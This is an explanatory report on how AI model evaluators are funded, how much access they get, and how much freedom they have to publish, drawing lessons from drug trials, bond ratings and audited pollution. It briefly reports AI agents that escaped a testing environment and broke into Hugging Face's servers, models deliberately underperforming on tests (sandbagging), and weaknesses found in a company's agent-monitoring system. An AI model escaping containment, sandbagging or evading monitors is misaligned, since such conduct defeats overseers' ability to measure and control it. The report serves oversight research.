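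*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). At the first ratio, if 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

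Careless methods do not seem to explain the difference. The reviewers found no difference in how well industry and other studies assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and industry studies more often satisfactorily hid who was receiving which treatment (blinding). But the conclusions of industry studies matched their own results less often. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks for bias miss whatever makes these studies more favourable.

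Part of the difference could have a cause other than bias. Sponsors weren't assigned to trials at random, and companies may mainly fund trials of drugs that already look promising. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 heavily cited trials paid for entirely by industry (92%), compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison can't show the full effect of industry money, because both groups received some.

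The pattern has exceptions. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, researchers without industry money found larger benefits than those with it, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

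### Bond ratings

A change in the credit-rating business provides a cleaner test of whether payment affects results. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. They measured how the gap between the agencies changed:

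effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's) after July 1974 − (S&P − Moody's) before

A change in the economy that made bonds riskier should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it would cancel out when the two are compared. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate that borrowers paid by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving them $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

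In the published version, Jiang and colleagues reported that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds on which it expected higher fees or whose borrowers had weaker credit. S&P had more to gain from a generous rating in the first case, and the borrowers did in the second. This makes it much harder to attribute the rise to a general change in S&P's methods.

The comparison shows that ratings rose but not which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict when investors paid. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that an agency paid by investors may also skew its ratings to suit them, though less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated. Anyone who moves benchmark funding away from an AI company should therefore ask which results the new funder would prefer.

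### What carries over to AI

The drug and bond studies show that sponsor funding can be associated with more favourable findings, even in fields with professional standards and seemingly sound methods. Some differences between those industries and AI make the problem look worse in AI.

A careless trial tends to hide a drug's effect, which hurts a company trying to show that the drug works. Northgate, however, benefits from a careless test of danger because it hopes to find none. The closest comparison in medicine is research on drugs' harmful side effects, but the Cochrane reviewers had only four papers on this. Their ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so we can learn almost nothing from it about whether industry funding affects a study's findings on harm.

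Bond ratings are a better guide to some kinds of AI evaluation than to others. A firm that reviews a company's risk report has to make a judgement and may hope for another contract, as a rating agency does. AI evaluators also have very few large customers. Once a benchmark with a fixed answer key exists, scoring models on it takes less judgement, so the hope of repeat business should affect the results less and the choice of questions should affect them more.

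AI evaluations are usually easier to repeat than drug trials. Repeating a drug trial takes years, but anyone with access to a model and a published benchmark can often repeat the test in days, so independent testers can catch some inflated scores quickly. They can't do this when the questions are secret or the model is unreleased, which is often the case for tests of dangerous abilities.

### How large is the effect in AI?

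The size of the effect in AI is unknown. No published study appears to compare company-funded evaluations of AI models with independent ones, and applying the drug industry's figure of 1.27 to AI would be a guess.

Researchers would have little material for such a comparison. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 developers' reports on models that anyone can download, and only eight included any evaluation by a third party. In 22 of the 40, the developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, which may have used different test conditions.

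Test conditions can change a model's score a great deal. Anthropic reported that a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. It attributed the gap to differences in settings, such as the wording of the instructions to the model. Someone who compared companies' scores with outsiders' scores without accounting for settings could easily mistake a gap like this for an effect of company funding.

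A good study of how funding affects results would give several evaluators the same models and the same freedom to choose their methods. It would randomly assign either the developer or someone else to pay each evaluator, and it would publish every result. Economists have done something similar with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. An AI version would require developers to give up control over who tests their models, at least during the experiment.

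## Access, contracts and the right to publish

If the biologists turn down Northgate's money and pay for their own test of Finch, they still need Northgate to give them access to the model. Northgate decides which version they get, how long they can use it and what else they learn about it. It also decides whether they may publish their findings and whether to invite them back when it builds its next model.

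### What an unpaid evaluator still needs

METR refuses AI companies' money but depends on them for access and free model use. This gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", as it said in the disclosure quoted by NPR, and it has described how that incentive affected its own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. A fifth company could therefore have joined, disliked its private results and left without readers knowing.

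METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. A careful editor might do the same, but an evaluator in METR's position might be tempted to keep an equally weak claim that flattered the company. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, though they did have that right for some earlier reports.

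An evaluator who cares only about safety can still feel this pressure. Suppose that after each test, Northgate invites the biologists back with probability q. The number of further tests they can expect is:

q + q² + q³ + … = q / (1 − q)

If q is 90%, they can expect nine more tests, but only four if a harsh report permanently lowers q to 80%. A small loss of goodwill would therefore take away more than half of their future chances to catch something dangerous. They might reasonably decide to soften a minor criticism, but readers of the report couldn't tell.

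Companies also control how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit that schedule and then got only four days, according to NPR. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

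A short deadline also limits the kind of test evaluators can run. In four days the biologists could put a hundred prepared questions to Finch, but they couldn't recruit 80 novices and watch them work in a laboratory. A company in a hurry can therefore unintentionally end up with the kind of evidence that least resembles the harm.

Evaluators also need information about the model. When METR tested OpenAI's o3, it warned that its set-up could not reliably catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. OpenAI later let several organisations read GPT-5's reasoning, which can help testers detect sandbagging.

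Publicly funded evaluators also depend on companies for access. The British government's AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

### The contracts OpenAI published

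In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under one agreement, a tester may use its results for noncommercial research and publication, provided that it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission and that OpenAI reviews the publication and approves it in writing.

OpenAI's broad definition of confidential information covers what a tester learns about the company's business and technology, the work the tester produces, and the terms of the agreement itself. It also covers unreleased models, their outputs, and anything a tester creates or discovers by using them. OpenAI considers each version of a model separately and counts it as unreleased if the public still can't use it on the date the tester proposes to publish.

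If Northgate used the same terms, Finch's score of 62 would be confidential, because it came from a version the public could not use. Releasing Finch might not change this, because if Northgate's engineers adjusted the model in the last week before release, the version the biologists tested would remain unreleased. The biologists would also need permission to show anyone the clause that stopped them from publishing the score.

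Another excerpt is more permissive. Most information, except trade secrets, stops being confidential after two years, and researchers may publish non-commercial results from the version OpenAI has released to the public. Testers may also disclose what a law or court requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Two years is still a long wait for a safety finding, because the company may have replaced the model several times by then.

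OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. The approval clause does not limit OpenAI to those reasons, so testers have to trust the company to apply it as described. OpenAI can point to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, all published after its review. But these examples can't show how often testers abandoned or weakened a report.

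OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the results, which rules out the most direct way to buy a favorable one. But a company could keep that promise, pay in full for an unfavorable result, and then refuse to let anyone publish it.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

AI companies have good reasons to want some control. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. METR, which works with several competing developers, said in February 2026 that it limits this risk by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and giving unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda".

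Evaluators can also be targets for theft. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a company deciding whether to give an evaluator access to its most valuable model would want to know about both incidents.

Some details are dangerous to publish, whoever owns them. If the biologists found that Finch could explain a difficult step in growing a pathogen, they shouldn't publish the explanation. Company review can also prevent honest mistakes, especially when a tester has had only four days to learn how the model works.

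These reasons justify some redactions, but not a general right to approve a report. The biologists could leave out Finch's explanation and still publish its score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it.

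A right of approval can also distort the public record even when every published report is honest. Suppose ten groups test Finch and five find a serious problem. Northgate approves all five reassuring reports but only two of the worrying ones. The public then sees seven reports, only two of which describe a problem, although half of the testers found one.

Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety findings. Techniques that let a company develop AI faster are commercially valuable, but they are also evidence of how soon its models might become dangerous. No contract wording can fully separate the two, so it matters a great deal who decides disputed cases.

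Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can say outside their reports. METR asks its staff to base comments about AI developers on public information alone, except in official communications. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it means some of the people who know most about the companies' practices can add little to public debate about them.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people told Reuters anonymously that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

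One of them said the companies were also discussing whether to have employees observe the evaluators at work and whether to bar evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Such a ban would help protect secrets, but it would also leave an evaluator with fewer companies to turn to after a dispute and make it harder to compare companies' practices.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

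A week later Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which Reuters described:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

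Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

SecureBio has much weaker rights. Its first task in this arrangement is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic has chosen both the subject and the document. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides establish a relationship. It will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. This caution is understandable, but it means SecureBio has to criticise the company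 that will decide whether to expand its rights.

METR's reports of 5 November were an early test of the top tier. METR criticised Anthropic's public risk report, which is good evidence that Anthropic does not have a veto. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, had reported in October that redactions would be limited and would cover areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. But Anthropic's cuts in November removed most of METR's best evidence, so although METR controlled its conclusions, it could not show readers much of the evidence for them.

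### Accenture's two jobs

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company, was to be Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Under a separate business relationship with Anthropic, Accenture also encourages companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. If Faculty reported a serious problem with Claude, another part of Accenture might find Claude harder to sell.

NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

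The arrangement doesn't appear to meet the conditions that more than 100 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, set out in an open letter that September. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. Accenture could keep the two teams apart and pay Faculty's staff regardless of Claude sales. That would protect individual evaluators from some pressure, but Accenture would still profit from both contracts.

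As of mid-October, Anthropic said its work with Faculty was at an early stage and that Faculty had more limited access and publication rights than METR. Faculty may therefore be less free than METR to criticise Anthropic, and may also have a stronger commercial reason not to.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators need people inside a company who can tell them where to look. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, relied on that kind of help when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment in July 2026 and broken into the servers of Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

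OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments. They told Reuters that their important conclusions remained and praised the access they eventually received. But they said they worried about deterring other companies from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident, and that this influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

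Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In early October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

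In a longer statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the three researchers had described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers give a very different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say which communication was at fault. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

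Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a joint letter, the three fired researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also said that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and then told an executive (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

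Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't fairly publish about former employees, and the researchers may have broken a rule without knowing it. But the dismissals could discourage cooperation with evaluators even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who doesn't know which conversations were forbidden may decide it is safest not to talk to evaluators at all. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing rules on what its staff may tell evaluators, without discussing the three cases.

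The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. In November OpenAI named METR one of its first four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

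OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

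Apollo has published some of the terms of its work with OpenAI. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

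The rule on confirmation helps keep rumors out of a safety report. OpenAI's restrictions on conversations are harder to defend. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee. Apollo can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wants to report a problem without OpenAI finding out will probably not go to Apollo.

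### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to agree on what evaluators should insist on before they test a model. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. SecureBio helped to write the standard, and SecureBio has explained how it applies each of the five main parts:

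| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does | What a company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Requests a version close to the one the public will get, and one without safeguards; reports if its access was inadequate | Which versions it provides, and for how long |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses funding and other conflicts; refuses payment that depends on results; lets no developer control its work | Whether to invite SecureBio again |
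| Freedom of analysis | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports | Which risks it asks SecureBio to examine |
| Transparent methods and results | Reports its tests, settings, results and period of access | How it presents the findings in its own report |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property; says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions | Which information it marks as confidential |

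SecureBio doesn't let developers redact a result to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding. It also keeps some test questions entirely to itself and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest, which helps it notice if a developer has trained a model on the test.

AEF-1's clauses on conflicts of interest have attracted the most detailed criticism. Clause 2.2 rules out evaluators that the developer controls organisationally or financially. Clause 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including any stake a competitor holds in the evaluator (2.4(3)) and whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor (2.4(5)). Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these clauses leave large gaps.

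The employment question covers only people who work for both organizations at the same time, so it misses someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both. Bak-Coleman found the job discussions in METR's own disclosures, which told readers more than the checklist required. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

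Clause 2.2 also applies only to the company whose model is under evaluation, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaching the clause. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

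The forum could close some of these gaps with a few extra questions. Banning everyone with a past connection would do more harm, because it would exclude many of the people who know how to test advanced models, who learned to do so at the companies that build them. Under rules that Bak-Coleman quotes, a panel on heart treatment guidelines lets a member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on recommendations that the tie affects. An evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee help design a test of an OpenAI model and leave the final judgement to colleagues.

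Disclosure works best when readers can use the information. Because SecureBio published its checklist, readers know that its test of Astra lasted four days and can put less weight on a reassuring result. Disclosing that an evaluator hopes to be invited back is less useful, because nobody knows how much that hope changed the report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this problem at all. The forum's open letter goes further and calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

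Disclosure also gives evaluators little extra bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". SecureBio could have refused a four-day test of Astra, but OpenAI could still have released the model, and the public would have had one fewer outside report about it.

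## Ways to pay evaluators without giving the company control

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, much as AI companies often choose and pay their evaluators. In 2009 a group of economists stopped some of the factories from choosing their auditors or setting their pay, and those auditors then reported pollution much more honestly.

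### The Gujarat experiment

The High Court of Gujarat set up the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution board. The rules already included some protection against conflicts of interest. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

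These safeguards did not work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with those of independent engineers who turned up unannounced. For particles in smoke, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

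The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund.
3. They fixed the fee in advance at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
4. They sent engineers to re-check a random fifth of the readings.

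In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy, as measured by the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The changes cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the new incentives made these same firms report more honestly. In response, factories reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

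The changes did not end false reporting. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same group of factories.

The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checks the readings. If factories still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will still attract business. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

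The auditors also had no say in the pollution limits, which the government had set and the pollution board could enforce. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Duflo and colleagues therefore tested whether auditors would report honestly when someone else had set the limits and could enforce them. AI companies, by contrast, usually set their own thresholds and decide what to do when a model crosses one.

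### Testing Finch the Gujarat way

Suppose an independent fund chose Northgate's biologists at random from a list of qualified groups, paid them a fixed fee, and had a second group recheck some of their work. Northgate could no longer pick biologists known for giving a model only one attempt at each question. The biologists would also have less reason to mark Finch's 12 half-right answers in Northgate's favor.

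Re-checking should be easier than in Gujarat, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while Northgate can keep an exact copy of the version of Finch that the biologists tested. If the fund re-checked a random fifth of all tests, an evaluator who skewed the results of five tests would have about a one-in-three chance of avoiding every re-check (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But some disagreements would be honest, because two careful biologists may differ on whether a half-right answer would help an amateur, whereas smoke contains a definite quantity of particles.

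Random assignment would be harder, because it needs enough evaluators who can do the same job. Gujarat's factories used 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised AI safety evaluators, including government ones, probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. Many evaluators also specialise, as SecureBio does in biology and Apollo Research does in deception. If only two groups could test Finch's knowledge of biology, Northgate would soon know both of them well. Random assignment would still prevent it from replacing one with the other after a bad report.

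The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their central fund themselves, so the experiment leaves open who should pay in the long run. There are six main options for AI:

| Source of money | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the criteria | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors decide whom to support | Usually the evaluator | A few donors can decide which risks get attention |
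| Pooled industry fund | AI companies, voluntarily | The fund's managers | The fund's managers | Companies may share the same blind spots, and can stop paying |
| Compulsory levy | AI companies, by law | A public body or independent fund | The law or the fund's board | Companies can lobby over the rate and the board |
| Insurance | Insurers, who recover the cost through premiums | Insurers | Insurers, based on the claims they might have to pay | Insurers have little reason to test for losses they don't cover |
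| Customers | Organisations that buy AI | Customers | Customers, for their own uses | Nobody pays on behalf of people who don't buy the product |
| Taxes | The public | The government | The government | Budgets and priorities change with politics |

Brundage and colleagues considered most of these options and declined to recommend one, because there is so little evidence about how well they work.

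### Donations, and what METR still gets free

METR is an example of an evaluator funded by donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR says its supporters also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. With this many donors, METR could probably keep operating if it displeased one of them.

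METR bans gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, including gifts made at an employee's direction, according to its *Why donate?*. The earlier policy that Elizabeth Barnes described allowed employees other than senior decision-makers to provide almost half of METR's funding. The ban is a sensible change because employees who own shares in a company may lose money if METR finds the company's models dangerous, and the old limit could have left METR heavily dependent on them.

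Money may no longer be METR's main problem. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work (measuring capabilities, assessing risks, and monitoring AI systems) could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. The roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026 would pay for almost five years of that work at $15 million a year. METR has since announced wider plans, including investigations of AI incidents, so the money may not last that long.

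METR still relies on AI companies for free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could reduce this dependence by paying the normal price for models already on sale, though that would not give it access to unreleased ones.

Other evaluators may depend much more on a single donor. Epoch AI reports that Coefficient Giving has given it at least $34.6 million since March 2025, including $8.5 million in April 2025 and the $22.7 million grant of October 2026. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in a subject, Epoch AI might struggle to replace the money.

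Donors also influence which risks evaluators study, even when they don't interfere with the methods. METR wants to help the world avoid "catastrophic mistakes" and concentrates on whether developers might lose control of their AI systems. A donor more concerned about harm to lonely users would have to look for another organisation, and might not find one as capable.

### The AI Safety Fund

If AI companies put their money into a shared fund, an evaluator who criticises one of them doesn't have to worry about losing that company's next contract. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, created one called the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors in October 2023. It has had $12 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), about a sixth of what METR raised in half a year.

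At first, the Meridian Institute, an organisation separate from the companies, administered the fund with the help of an advisory committee. The committee was to include "experts from AI companies" alongside independent experts and people with experience of making grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. So the companies had a say in the fund from the beginning, though not sole control.

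The fund gave its first $4 million to 12 recipients it had invited to apply. It would pay only for research on models already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund could pay grantees to study Finch after its release, but not to help decide whether Northgate should release it.

The AI Safety Fund opened its next round, for biosecurity research, to all applicants. Its *RFP* (2024) offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project. It stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that views critical of them would not rule out a grant. Applicants could propose their own topics within biosecurity. Reviewers would judge proposals on eight criteria, including feasibility, technical qualifications, and how directly the work applied to the most advanced models.

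The fund changed managers before awarding these grants. Applications closed in January 2025, when the Meridian Institute ran the fund independently. In June, the institute announced that it was closing down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, then took over the fund and, in November, awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The Forum's member companies pay for its work and their representatives make up its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's 2025 annual report lists six board members, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

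The Frontier Model Forum said it chose the 11 winners from more than 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process", but its announcement did not name the reviewers. The process may well have been fair, and the winners included two serious evaluators, Apollo Research and SecureBio. But both also test the member companies' models, so they now have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the whole group.

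SecureBio used a grant from the fund to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, some of which include original photographs and microscope images. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. If a single company had paid for the test, it might have kept it private.

A shared fund offers little protection against assumptions that all the companies share. If Northgate and its rivals all leave dependence on chatbots off their lists, pooling their money will not add it. About $2.8 million would remain after the two rounds of grants, before any running costs. The Forum plans to spend what is left on narrow research projects that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security.

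### A fund modelled on boiler inspectors

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a larger and more independent pool, the AI Assessment Fund. They took the idea from Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into a system that now also covers cars and medical devices.

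Under the proposal, AI companies would pay into the fund, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would have to rotate between companies. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding the AI Safety Fund. They pointed to the Meridian Institute's role as a precedent for independent management, although Meridian had announced its closure the month before.

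These protections go well beyond those of the AI Safety Fund. Rotation alone would probably not be enough, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest. But a fund that chose the evaluators would also prevent a company from picking a lenient one, and it could add re-checks.

The comparison with boilers is weaker when it comes to the companies' motives. A brewer whose boiler explodes loses the boiler and perhaps the brewery, so brewers had good reason to pay for strict inspections. But if Finch helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would have no connection to Northgate. An industry that bears little of the damage has less reason to pay for a strict inspector, and it could stop contributing to a voluntary fund if the fund's findings became too expensive.

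### What a levy would raise

A government could make the payments compulsory. Careless companies would then have to contribute as well as careful ones, and no company could stop paying after a bad report.

Koivula and Tlaie's suggested rate shows how small the payments could be. They proposed that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or five cents in every hundred dollars. They put the leading companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion, so the contributions would be:

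0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The larger contribution would pay for METR's $15 million programme more than three times over. The smaller one would cover almost two-thirds of it.

The choice of what to levy could matter more than the rate. Capital spending includes data centres that a company builds but not computing power that it rents. Suppose Northgate rents all its computers and earns $20 billion a year from its models. A levy on capital spending would raise almost nothing from Northgate, while 0.05% of its revenue would be $10 million. To pay for the whole METR programme by itself, Northgate would have to contribute:

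$15 million / $20 billion = 0.075% of its revenue

A levy on revenue has a different problem, because a company may train a dangerous model long before it has anything to sell. A government could avoid both problems by charging for the computing power a company uses, whether it owns the computers or rents them.

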